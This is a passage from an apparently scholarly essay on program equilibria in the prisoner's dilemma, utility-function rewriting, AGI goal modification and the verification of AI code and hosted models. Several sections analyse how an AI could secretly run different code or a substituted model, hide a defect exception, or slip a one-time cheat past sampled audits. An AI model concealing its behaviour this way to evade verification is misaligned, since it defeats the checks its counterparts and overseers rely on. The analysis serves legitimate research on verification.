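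*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) gives some support to the objection that simulation brings repetition back in another form. It studies players who can jointly observe a simulation of their own interaction, in which the simulated players may be able to do the same. This setting is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. But the equivalence concerns what the players can achieve in equilibrium, and they still receive payoffs only once. Simulation lets them respond to a defection before they make their only real move, whereas in ordinary repeated play they have to wait for the next round.

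The paper warns that joint simulation could in theory make things worse, because a repeated game can have worse equilibria than the original game. Its authors expect people to adopt joint simulation only when they all hope to gain. This is less of a concern in the prisoner's dilemma, because no program equilibrium gives a designer less than mutual defection does.

### What the program gives up

Unlike FairBot, εGroundedFairBot can be exploited. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability *ε* and gets 0 when it does. An opponent that randomizes can exploit it more often, because the opponent may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. If *ε* is 0.1 and the opponent cooperates half the time, εGroundedFairBot cooperates while the opponent defects in 27.5% of games. But the opponent's designer gets only 1.6 on average, less than the 2 from always cooperating.

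Filan also called the long chains wasteful. Two programs that cooperate by proof need only find the proof, whereas two simulators take longer the smaller *ε* is. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognize the pattern and compute the result without running every step. That would help only with opponents whose code the compiler can analyze. An opponent with its own time limit is harder to deal with. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which copies its opponent's move if a simulation finishes within a second and defects otherwise. BudgetBot may run out of time simulating εGroundedFairBot and therefore defect.

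Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Filan thought this "pretty sad". Oesterheld was less sure, because a CooperateBot submitted by a designer who knows the field may be part of a larger plan. Suppose the designer tosses a coin to choose between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. The other designer's program can read whichever one the coin selects, but the designer has to decide in advance how it will treat each. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains one point when it faces CooperateBot and loses two when it faces the other program, so it loses half a point on average.

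A program has no such reason to hold back against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Whether to exploit CooperateBot therefore depends on where it came from, which may not be clear from its code. It is also hard to build a simulator that exploits CooperateBot without spoiling cooperation with others. The simulator would need to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the simulator defected, and it isn't clear what to simulate to find out. Oesterheld suggests adding a special check for opponents that never look at their input, but he regards this as a trick rather than a real solution.

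### Looking back more than one round

εGroundedFairBot sees only one earlier move, so it cannot carry out strategies that depend on a longer history. One such strategy is *grim trigger*, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. To see more of the history, a program would have to start several simulations. If each run starts two simulations whenever it doesn't stop, it starts 2 − 2*ε* on average. With *ε* at 0.1, that is 1.8, so the tenth generation would contain about 357 runs on average, and the process might never end. The same problem arises with three players if each program simulates both of the others.

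*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) avoids this by making all the simulations stop at the same point. Each program's input includes a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04.

1. The program counts the numbers before the first one below *ε*. There are three, so it acts as though three rounds have already taken place.
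2. To find the most recent moves, it runs every program, including itself, on the list without 0.62. Those runs count two earlier rounds.
3. To find the moves before that, it removes 0.35 as well, and then 0.81. The runs that start at 0.04 have no earlier rounds to look at, so they move immediately.
4. It puts these moves together into a history and chooses its own move by a strategy for the repeated game, such as grim trigger.

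Many of the simulations are duplicates. If the program doesn't store their results, its average running time is infinite for small *ε*, even though it halts with probability one. Storing the results makes the average finite.

If all the programs receive the same list, they all see the same simulated history. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case that is as broad as the one for repeated games. For a small enough *ε*, the programs can sustain any average payoffs that players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than their threat point. In the base game, these include unequal payoffs, such as 1.2 for Row and 2.4 for Column.

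Unlike CliqueBot, these programs do not need identical code, but their designers need to agree on a source of random numbers, a value of *ε* and a way of counting rounds. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of randomness, and it isn't obvious which one everybody would use. Programs with different values of *ε* still halt, according to Oesterheld, but they no longer correspond neatly to players in a repeated game.

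### Three pirates and a lawyer

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own in its simulations. Two programs may then simulate different histories, and one may punish a defection that didn't occur in the other's simulation.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. If only one does, a defector still gets 14.

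Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a private random number. Each of the other programs detects this in its simulations at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate then gets 9. The rest of the time, the first pirate gets 14 by defecting and 10 by cooperating, for an average of 13. The overall average is

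(9/16 × 9) + (7/16 × 13) = 10.75.

This is more than the 10 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The others could defect as a punishment instead, but the first pirate would still average more than 10. With a shared list, the other two programs would see the same defections and could hire lawyers together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared list, no programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation among these pirates, provided that the programs don't punish anyone by refusing to halt.

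Private randomness can also be a problem with two players. Suppose one player can keep $3 or send it to the other, which doubles it to $6. The receiver's program then either keeps all of it or returns $4. If the sender simulates that program once and sends the money only when the simulation returns $4, the receiver can gain by keeping everything a quarter of the time. The sender will then send the money 75% of the time, and the receiver will average $3 whenever it arrives, or $2.25 overall, compared with $2 from always returning $4. The sender can prevent this by running two independent simulations and sending the money only if both return $4, which lowers the receiver's average from the same strategy to about $1.69. The extra simulation doesn't start a growing tree of simulations here, because the receiver's program can make its choice without simulating anyone.

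The base game avoids these losses because its payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is the sum of a separate effect from each player's move, as in 1 + 2*q* − *p*. A punishment therefore lowers a defector's payoff by the same amount whether or not it coincides with a real defection. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games like this, even with private random numbers. Two designers with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 can therefore sustain any pair of average payoffs above 1 that their programs can produce by randomizing independently.

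### Simulators against provers

One designer might submit a program that simulates its opponent, and the other a program that searches for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof two sides of the same coin, since a completed simulation proves what the simulated program does. The two kinds of program may still fail to cooperate.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that εGroundedFairBot and FairBot do cooperate:

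1. If PA proves that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates. This follows from FairBot's code.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then so does εGroundedFairBot, either immediately or by copying.
3. PA can therefore prove that if εGroundedFairBot's cooperation is provable, it will happen. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it does happen, so FairBot finds the proof and both cooperate.

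This argument still works in PA when the program makes a random choice. One can treat the choice as a string of bits that the program receives as input, and check the strings that make it stop separately from those that make it simulate.

The argument is even easier for a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", because that statement follows directly from εGroundedFairBot's code, without Löb's theorem.

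PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove defect against DefectBot, so it would defect against εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability *ε*. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least *θ*. This version and εGroundedFairBot cooperate with each other if *θ* is no more than 1 − *ε*. CliqueBot remains incompatible with all of these programs.

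The table shows the average payoffs when *ε* is 0.1.

| Opponent | εGroundedFairBot's designer | Opponent's designer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CliqueBot | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot, *θ* above 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| PrudentBot, *θ* at most 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

So two designers who haven't agreed on a method can choose different ones and still get 2 each. Oesterheld's proofs mostly don't account for the limits on proof length that a real program would need. Against DupocBot, εGroundedFairBot would need at most one simulation, since DupocBot never runs its opponent. But that simulation would include DupocBot's whole search for a proof, which could take far longer than running a chain of ten simple programs.

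## Agents that rewrite their utility function instead of committing

Committing to a program such as CliqueBot or FairBot changes what happens in the game without changing what either agent wants. An agent that can edit its own code could instead replace its utility function before the game with one that ranks the four outcomes differently, and then do whatever it now prefers. This *utility rewriting* can produce the same moves as a commitment, but the agent leaves the game with different preferences.

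### A game in two stages

Pavel Panchekha, in *Solving the Prisoners’ Dilemma*, puts a choice of values before the game itself:

1. Each agent chooses a utility function, without knowing what the other is choosing.
2. Each learns which utility function the other now has.
3. They play the dilemma once, and each tries to get the best outcome by its new utility function.

Each agent chooses its new utility function by its original one, so the original payoffs still measure how well it has done.

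An agent that wants points gets no more of them by rewriting its utility function to make every outcome wonderful, and points are what it cares about when it decides whether to rewrite. In *Preference's Progress*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (1991) considers the objection that an agent might make this change to raise its utility. He answers that utility only records what an agent prefers and how strongly, and is not a commodity that agents try to accumulate. Rewriting can therefore help only by changing what the other agent does, which requires the other agent to know about it.

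### Altruists face the same dilemma

Suppose an agent adds *w* times the other's payoff to its own. If it cooperates with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, its new utility is

(1 + 2*q* − *p*) + *w*(1 + 2*p* − *q*) = 1 + *w* + (2 − *w*)*q* + (2*w* − 1)*p*.

Only the last term depends on the agent's own move, and it is positive when *w* is above 1/2. By cooperating, the agent gives up one point and the other gains two, so cooperating is worthwhile if the agent values the other's points more than half as much as its own. Because the term does not contain *q*, cooperation is dominant whenever *w* is above 1/2. With *w* at 3/4, for example, the agent values mutual cooperation at 3.5, exploiting a cooperator at 3, being exploited at 2.25, and mutual defection at 1.75. Cooperating is better by half a point whether the other agent cooperates or defects.

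Two such altruists are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and they get 2 points each. But each first had to choose to become an altruist. If the only alternative is to stay selfish, the original payoffs for that choice are as follows.

| | Column: altruist | Column: selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: altruist** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: selfish** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This reduces to the base game. An altruist plays like CooperateBot and a selfish agent plays like DefectBot, so staying selfish is dominant. Both agents stay selfish and each get a payoff of 1.

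A wider choice of weights doesn't help, because the agent defects at every weight below 1/2 and cooperates at every weight above it, whatever the other agent is like. At exactly 1/2 the agent is indifferent, so it could cooperate with other indifferent agents and defect against everyone else, but its tie-breaking rule would determine that choice, not its utility function.

### A distaste for exploiting cooperators

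Panchekha's agents acquire a narrower preference, a dislike of betraying cooperators. His payoffs are 6 for exploiting a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. An agent with this dislike lowers its payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 6 to 4. It then prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, because 5 is more than 4, but still prefers to defect against a defector. Panchekha suggests one might call this conscience or shame, though the argument doesn't assume that agents have emotions.

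If either agent keeps the 6, both defect and get 1. If both change it to 4, the game has three equilibria: both cooperate, both defect, or each cooperates with probability 1/2. So both agents can rationally choose the new utility function and then cooperate for 5 each. (Panchekha puts the randomized equilibrium at 2.5 each, which is its value by the new utilities. By the original ones it is 3, because a quarter of the time the agent exploits a cooperator and gets 6.)

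Unlike a fine for defecting, this distaste takes no points away from the defector, so exploiting a cooperator is still worth as much under the original payoffs.

In the base game, suppose an agent subtracts *g* points from the 3 for exploiting a cooperator. If it expects the other to cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* to it, and defecting is worth

(3 − *g*)*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + (2 − *g*)*q*.

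An agent does better by cooperating when *q*, its confidence that the other will cooperate, is above 1/*g*, where *g* is its distaste in points. With a distaste of 2 points, it cooperates if it is more than 50% confident, and with a distaste of 10 points, it needs to be more than 10% confident. But however strong its distaste, an agent that is sure the other will defect gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

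The table gives the row agent's original payoff when it can stay selfish, become an altruist or adopt this conditional preference with *g* above 1. It leaves out the randomized equilibrium.

| | Selfish | Altruist | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Altruist** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Conditional** | 1 | 2 | 2 or 1 |

The conditional agent resembles FairBot. It gets 1 against a selfish agent, and it cooperates with an altruist that it could have exploited, as FairBot does with CooperateBot. The two differ in the bottom right cell. FairBot's search for a proof determines its move, and by Löb's theorem two FairBots cooperate. A conditional utility function only determines what an agent wants to do given what it expects, and leaves open what it should expect.

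If two conditional agents do cooperate, neither would have gained by choosing another utility function, since a selfish agent would have got 1 and an altruist the same 2. The tie with the altruist is a weakness in the longer run, because some agents in a population of conditional agents could become altruists without lowering their payoff, and selfish agents could then enter and exploit them.

MacIntosh noticed the problem of expectations too. He considers two agents who each assign a utility of 40 to mutual cooperation, 30 to exploiting the other, 20 to mutual defection and 10 to being exploited. If each thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, both moves have an expected utility of 25. Both agents want mutual cooperation most, but their preferences alone give neither a reason to expect it. The problem disappears if one of them moves first in public. That agent can cooperate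 and rely on the other to follow, because the other now wants to reciprocate, unlike the neighbor in the farmer's dilemma.

For moves made in secret, MacIntosh designs a more detailed ranking, from most to least preferred:

1. Defecting against unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors, and anyone the agent knows has defected or probably will.
2. Mutual cooperation.
3. Cooperating with agents who choose as if they had the same two top preferences.
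4. Exploiting such an agent.
5. Being exploited.

An agent with this ranking prefers cooperating with a like-minded agent to exploiting it, so it has a reason to cooperate apart from any reward it expects. Like PrudentBot, it also gets the 3 points by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. MacIntosh describes the other agent by its two top preferences to avoid circularity. If two agents each preferred "to cooperate if the other prefers to cooperate", neither would yet have a definite preference.

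The exception for probable defectors, however, seems to make mutual defection possible again. If two of these agents expect each other to defect, each counts as a probable defector, and both can defect without going against their rewritten utility functions. MacIntosh included the exception to protect an agent that discovers the other has failed to act on its preferences. Without it, the agent would cooperate with every like-minded agent it met and get 0 from any that malfunctioned.

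### Preferences that evolve

In 1987, the economist Robert Frank asked whether purely self-interested people would want a conscience if they could choose their own utility functions. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modeled a similar two-stage process in which preferences evolve instead of being chosen. People in the model act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. In the simple game Güth and Yaari studied, a preference for reciprocity was stable when players could see each other's preferences.

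Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya analyzed the question much more generally in 2007. If everyone can see one another's preferences, a stable population must reach the efficient outcome, which in the base game is 2 points each. A population of defectors is not stable, because a few newcomers who cooperate only with one another do better than the defectors, as Howard's CliqueBots do better than the DefectBots. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so in the base game everyone defects.

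### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

David Gauthier wanted to keep the preferences and change only the way a person acts on them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a *straightforward maximizer* always makes the move that is best for itself. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with others who have the same disposition and otherwise defects. If people can recognize each other's dispositions, they do better as constrained maximizers, for the same reason that a player does better by submitting CliqueBot than DefectBot. Gauthier then argues that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when another act would be better for the agent.

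MacIntosh replies that the disposition stops paying before the agent has to act on it:

1. While the other agent is still deciding, the constrained disposition is useful because it leads the other to cooperate.
2. Once the other has chosen, the disposition can have only one more effect, which is to make its owner cooperate and lose a point.
3. At that moment the most profitable disposition is the straightforward one. By Gauthier's own standard, the agent should adopt it and defect.
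4. The other agent can foresee this, and so it defects as well.

Gauthier could answer that an agent that was going to drop its disposition would never have won the other's cooperation, so a rational agent adopts a disposition it will keep. MacIntosh considers several versions of this reply, including one on which the rational disposition is the one that is best overall. He finds the same fault in each, which is that the best overall disposition changes after the other agent has chosen. He grants that if the disposition is truly irrevocable, both agents cooperate and do well, but he thinks it then merely causes them to cooperate, without making it rational to do so.

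MacIntosh says he isn't assuming his conclusion, since he grants Gauthier's standard and applies it at each moment. But he assumes that the most recent application overrules the earlier one, and someone who thinks a rational agent can settle a question in advance need not accept that.

MacIntosh concludes that the agent should change its preferences because doing so serves the ones it already has. Once it wants to cooperate with agents like itself, cooperating serves its new preferences, so it will make the same choice however often it reconsiders.

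Much of this dispute does not matter to the designer of a program. Gauthier's people adopt a disposition and then have to live with it, so the same person who was glad to adopt it is later tempted to drop it. A designer who submits CliqueBot has no later decision to make, and the program runs as written. The designer wanted a cause of cooperation that nobody can revoke, and this is one. The difficulty returns for an agent that keeps running and can edit itself, because it is both designer and program. It needs either a commitment that it cannot undo or preferences that give it no reason to try.

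### The day after the game

Commitment and rewriting can lead to the same 2 points, but they differ in other ways. The committed agent in the table has bound itself to play as CliqueBot or FairBot would.

| | Committed agent | Altruist (*w* above 1/2) | Conditional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it wants afterwards** | What it wanted before | Points for both sides | What it wanted before, except to exploit a cooperator |
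| **Against a known defector** | Defects and gets 1 | Cooperates and gets 0 | Defects and gets 1 |
| **In a later, unrelated decision** | Acts as it always would have | Still gives up points to help the other side | Depends on how broadly it understands "exploit" |
| **What the other must verify** | The rule that will produce this move | The utility function, and that it controls the move | The utility function, that it controls the move, and what the agent expects |

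Yudkowsky's story of humanity and the paperclip maximizer shows how much the third row can matter. Suppose the passage between the dimensions stays open for one more day and humanity finds four more units of substance S. The maximizer has no move left and cannot reward or punish anyone. Each unit would save a billion people in humanity's dimension. In the maximizer's dimension, two of the units would make two paperclips each, and the other two would make one each.

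If humanity had only committed to its move, it would keep all four units. If it had instead rewritten its utility function to value each paperclip as much as 750 million lives, it would send two units through the passage, because it would value two paperclips at 1.5 points and a billion lives at 1. It would trade two billion lives for four paperclips without regret. By its original values, it would lose two points on the second day, after gaining at most one on the first by turning mutual defection into mutual cooperation.

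The conditional agent would probably keep everything, since nobody is cooperating with it in this decision. But that depends on what it counts as exploiting a cooperator. If that includes withholding things from anyone who has cooperated with it in the past, it too may send some of the substance away.

The last row of the table shows what the other agent has to check. If an agent commits to a move, the other needs to inspect only the code that will make that move. If an agent rewrites its utility function, the other also has to check that the new function governs what the agent does, because a utility function has no effect unless the rest of the program acts on it. A conditional agent requires still more checking. Panchekha points out in *Moral Prisoners* that two agents can both change what they want and still defect, because each believes the other has not changed. His argument works only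 if both agents' current preferences and their rationality are common knowledge.

Panchekha then defines a *moral* agent as one that, in any game, will act on whichever utility function leads to the best outcome by its original one, and that others know will do so. Such agents would still be tempted to announce a change without making it, and he leaves open whether anything could stop them.

Rewriting has one advantage over a commitment. A committed agent would still prefer the 3 points from defecting, and if it is clever it may look for a way around its commitment. An agent that has rewritten its utility function no longer has that motive.

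### The designer's view and the program's

At the end of his 2026 conversation with Filan, Oesterheld said that two cooperating copies of CliqueBot aren't rational, since they just do what their code specifies. A program that others read and simulate could ask what it should do, which is a difficult question in decision theory. The person who writes the program could ask which code to submit, which Oesterheld finds less philosophical. He doesn't think anyone has fully settled how these two points of view fit together.

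CliqueBot has no preferences of its own, but an agent would play exactly as CliqueBot does if it maximized a utility function that assigns 1 to cooperating with an exact copy of CliqueBot, 1 to defecting against any other program, and 0 to anything else. One can write such a function for every program that halts, even one that cooperates only when the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a". So one can redescribe any commitment as a utility function over the agent's own actions and the opponent's code.

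MacIntosh needs something like this for his own proposal. Some of his readers suggested that a "preference" for cooperating with certain agents is actually a principle, meaning a rule for choosing how to act on one's preferences. He answers that an agent's own actions are part of the outcome, so an agent can want to have cooperated more than it wants a shorter prison sentence. If utility is only a record of choices, CliqueBot has the invented utility function in the same sense that anything has one.

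Still, the invented function and the altruist's behave differently when the circumstances change. Suppose that cooperating cost 1.75 points instead of 1 and still gave the other side 2. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, since mutual cooperation would leave each side a quarter of a point better off than mutual defection. An altruist with *w* at 3/4 would now defect, because it values the other's 2 points at only 1.5, but CliqueBot would keep cooperating with its copy. And when there is substance S to divide and no opponent, the invented function gives every division the same value, so the agent would have to use its original utility function to decide, as a committed agent does anyway.

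Committing and rewriting therefore differ partly in how many decisions they affect. A new preference that covered only this move in this game, against this kind of opponent, would work as a commitment and change little else. The more decisions the new preference covers, the more the agent may lose, measured by its original values.

A designer who submits a separate program still ranks the outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 after the game. When an agent rewrites itself, there may be nobody left who ranks them that way, and the 2 points it gets are measured by the utility function it has given up.

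### Why an AI might change its goals

People who think about advanced AI usually expect it to protect its goals. A paperclip maximizer would adopt the goal of making thumbtacks only if doing so led to more paperclips, which it almost never would. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) look for exceptions. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI with abilities as general as a person's.) Steve Omohundro had described one such exception in 2008, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would hurt it, and shows this to its enemies, who then leave it alone.

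Miller and colleagues extend the idea to promises. An AGI wants Alice to be nice to it and offers her a reward if she is. But once she has been nice, it has no reason to reward her. Alice knows this, so she is mean. If the AGI could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, she would be nice and get her reward, and the AGI would be better off by its old utility function. They expect an AGI to make such a change only if the change would serve its current goals. This will usually require that the AGI cares how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its utility function.

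They also ask why the AGI doesn't keep its goals and just behave as the new utility function would require, if that behavior leads to better results by the old one. They answer that changing the utility function can itself be part of the best behavior. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts different values, and who would not be satisfied if the agent only acted as if it had.

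The prisoner's dilemma has no real counterpart to the villain's demand. An opponent gets the same 2 points from a cooperator whatever the cooperator wants, so it has a reason to look at the cooperator's values only if they help it predict the move. If agents can read and trust a rule for this one move, the puzzle returns, and an agent may as well keep its goals.

Soares had defended a similar idea about people in *Dark Arts of Rationality*. The essay used the prisoner's dilemma to introduce the claim that it can be rational to pursue one's terminal goals by changing them, where terminal goals are the things one wants for their own sake.

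Miller and colleagues challenge the strong form of the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, whatever the environment. They argue that a more intelligent AGI would understand game theory better and so make different changes to its goals. They exempt an AGI far more powerful than everyone around it, since it need not care how others treat it.

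At the other extreme, they imagine many AGIs competing for barely enough resources to survive. Every day each one meets a random partner in a game with some features of a prisoner's dilemma, and the only reliable way to agree to cooperate is to show suitable values. The larger the share of its utility function an AGI devotes to influencing others, the more resources it gets. Competition then pushes this share toward 100%, leaving almost nothing of the original goals. The AGIs would all prefer to agree on a limit, but each would gain by secretly exceeding it. Here too, the choice of values becomes a prisoner's dilemma, but the defectors are the agents that rewrite themselves the most.

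### Binding the acts and keeping the goals

Miller and colleagues also describe how rewriting a utility function can go badly wrong by the agent's original standard. To seal an alliance, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer each adopt a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Both expect more of what they originally wanted. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new utility function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peacetime outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goals it had at the time.

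The paperclip maximizer could have protected itself by making its new utility function reject any later change that was worse for paperclips. But an ally may not trust an agent that keeps its old goals in reserve. If the two agents had instead committed to dividing their resources equally, the paperclip maximizer would still have wanted paperclips when the threat came. It might then have gone to war, which could also have been a disaster, but it would at least have judged the war by its effect on the number of paperclips.

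A general change of values can also hurt an agent in situations unrelated to the reason for the change. Suppose an AGI has made itself unable to lie and later has to defend a castle, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and only raid the fields if it can't tell which it is facing. An honest defender of a strong castle will announce its strength, so silence reveals a weak one, and the honest defender loses the castle half the time. If the defender is known to be capable of lying, the attacker can't rely on what it says and only raids the fields, which may well be better for the defender on average. A commitment to keep one particular promise to Alice would not have affected the castle's defense.

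Rewriting a utility function and making a commitment share some dangers. Panchekha suspected that agents could not change their values in ways that helped them by hurting others, but Miller and colleagues give an apparent counterexample. Two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and one of them makes itself hate any share below $80. The other will probably settle for $20. A visible commitment to refuse less than $80 would have the same effect, and if both agents use either method, they get nothing. In the base game, an agent that stays selfish can always get at least 1 by defecting.

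Rewriting is a stronger option than committing when an agent cannot foresee every situation a commitment would need to cover. An agent that has come to value keeping its word will try to do so even in situations it did not anticipate. But the ability to rewrite can also weaken trust. Miller and colleagues note that an AGI that breaks a promise could win back its partners by changing its utility function afterwards, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation.

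None of this favors rewriting in a single game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and code that both sides can read. A commitment already earns the agent 2 points. A new utility function earns no more than that in the game, and it may make every later decision worse by the agent's original values.

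## Agents that see only part of each other's code

Every program so far has read its opponent's exact code. Two AI systems that meet in practice may have much less information, perhaps only the other's claims about its code, the results of a few tests, or the knowledge that one company built them both. Whether they can still cooperate depends on whether this information would be different if one of them were going to defect.

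### Is it the code that runs?

The forum post *reformalizing pd* describes a tournament for programs that read each other's source code. It suggests entering a looser version of CliqueBot that cooperates if the opponent's code begins with the same block of text as its own, whatever comes after. A reader objected that this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because someone has to guarantee that the code each program reads is the code the other will run. The reader argued that a real prisoner's dilemma has no such guarantor, and that seeing the code is useless without one. The poster agreed that it was a different game, but thought it worth studying because real agents know something about each other, and complete knowledge is a natural place to start.

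The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a designer displays a program that cooperates but secretly runs DefectBot. The other program discovers the swap before it moves with probability *d*, in which case it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. The cheating designer gets

3(1 − *d*) + *d* = 3 − 2*d*

on average, and an honest one gets 2. Cheating therefore pays unless the chance of discovery is above 1/2. Discovery after the move comes too late in a one-shot game.

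Other commenters pointed out that reading the right text may not be enough either. If the same machine instruction means "if equal" on one computer and "if not equal" on another, a program that compares code will do opposite things on the two machines. One commenter suggested that AIs could send probes to inspect each other at random. Another replied that parts that each look innocent can together form a backdoor. The only workable method this commenter had seen was "proof by construction", in which, roughly, the two sides jointly build the agent that will play, so that each sees what goes into it. Hardware that can be proved safe might also be slower or more expensive, which could affect whether AIs cooperate.

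### A shared arena

The agents may be able to keep their own code secret by each writing a separate negotiating program, simple enough to analyze, and submitting it to an arena that runs both programs and reveals only the result. Even people, who have no source code to show, could take part.

But an agent can submit an honest negotiator and then ignore the result. The arena solves this only if it makes the moves itself. Bill and Rose, for example, would have to hand over their caps before the programs ran, and the arena would then distribute them according to the result.

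*NDAI Agreements* (2025) works out a concrete version for the sale of an invention. A buyer who has seen the invention can use it without paying, so the inventor shows nothing and there is no sale. The paper proposes that each side delegate the decision to a program inside a *trusted execution environment*, secure hardware that keeps outsiders from reading or altering what runs there. If the hardware is secure, each side learns only as much about the other's private information as the final outputs reveal. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the negotiating programs are language models. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the commitment to pay in a single transaction, so neither side can take one and withhold the other. The hardware is now the guarantor that the reader asked for, and both sides have to trust whoever made it.

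A program could still keep a hidden copy of whatever it reads in the arena. *Conditional Recall* discusses *one-time programs*, which run exactly once and then provably delete their secrets. If agents were submitted in this form, nobody could run them repeatedly to look for a way to exploit them.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes checking an agent's actions instead of its code. In its example, an agent arranging a trip may spend at most 2,000, disclose data only to the consulate and book only hotels with a rating of at least 7. The agent must attach a proof to each action showing that it keeps to these terms, and a small proof checker blocks any action whose proof is faulty. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the untrusted agent does the complicated part of the work. If two players can write down in advance which actions count as defecting, such a contract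 is a commitment in the strict sense. Each player has to trust the contract and the checker, but doesn't need to know how the other agent thinks.

### Checking which model is running

Most recent work on verifying AI models addresses a more ordinary worry, that a provider charges for one language model and runs a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that uses only the model's answers. The customer sends ordinary questions to both the provider and a trusted copy of the model, and compares how often each answer comes back. Each audit uses at most a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text) of output. To pass the test on arbitrary questions, a provider would in effect have to run the real model.

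In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider keeps the model secret but proves that it ran the model honestly on a small random sample of requests. That should catch a provider who cheats often, but a designer in a one-shot dilemma needs to cheat only once. If the sample covers 1% of requests, a designer who swaps the model once has a 99% chance of going undetected, and honesty is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

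The method in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) examines only the summaries of a model's reasoning that a service shows its users. According to the paper, some other methods require access to the model's internal activity or to trusted instruments that record it, and others rely on the provider to report truthfully which model it used.

All these checks concern which model is running. A player in the prisoner's dilemma also needs to know what the model will do, and the same model may cooperate or defect depending on its owner's instructions.

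### Two designers with hidden code

Suppose two people each build an AI, and the AIs play the base game once with no way to see or verify each other's code. Each designer receives their own AI's points. Both designers might like to use a decision theory that cooperates with agents like itself, but each could add an exception that makes the AI defect in this one game. The other AI cannot see the exception, so it will respond as before, and the designer who added the exception gains a point.

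Defenders of cooperation answer that the argument about copies also applies to the designers, because their choices are not independent if both reason this way. The argument is weaker here because two people are much less alike than two runs of one program.

Suppose a fraction *f* of all AIs use the cooperative theory and all make the same choice, while the rest always defect, and no AI can tell which kind it has met. If the cooperative AIs cooperate, each gets 2*f* on average, and if they defect, each gets 1. So they should cooperate only if *f* is above 1/2, meaning that more than half of all AIs use the theory. Even then, an AI that always defects gets 1 + 2*f* on average, one point more than a cooperative AI. A designer who thinks their choice won't affect what other designers build will therefore build an AI that always defects.

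For the same reason, an AI that already defects gains nothing by secretly rewriting itself to cooperate.

### A program that receives a belief

Duclaux and colleagues model the cases between hidden code and full access by giving each program a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. Both designers choose from the same finite library of programs, and a belief is a list of probabilities for the programs in that library. A fixed rule, the *transparency map*, determines the belief from the program that the opponent submitted. With full transparency, the belief assigns 100% to that program, and with no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

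A program such as DupocBot needs a new rule for acting on a belief. It works out what it would do against each program in the belief. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its *caution*. Suppose its caution is 0.8 and its belief assigns 85% to another DupocBot and 15% to DefectBot. It cooperates, since 0.85 is more than 0.8. If the opponent is DefectBot, DupocBot gets 0. This version can be exploited, unlike a DupocBot that can read its opponent's code, because its proofs may be about a program it isn't facing.

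### When a change of move goes unnoticed

Duclaux and colleagues use this model to prove when partial information makes no difference to the outcome. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every move, the library contains a substitute that

- gives the opponent's program the same belief as the original does, and
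- makes that move when it receives that belief.

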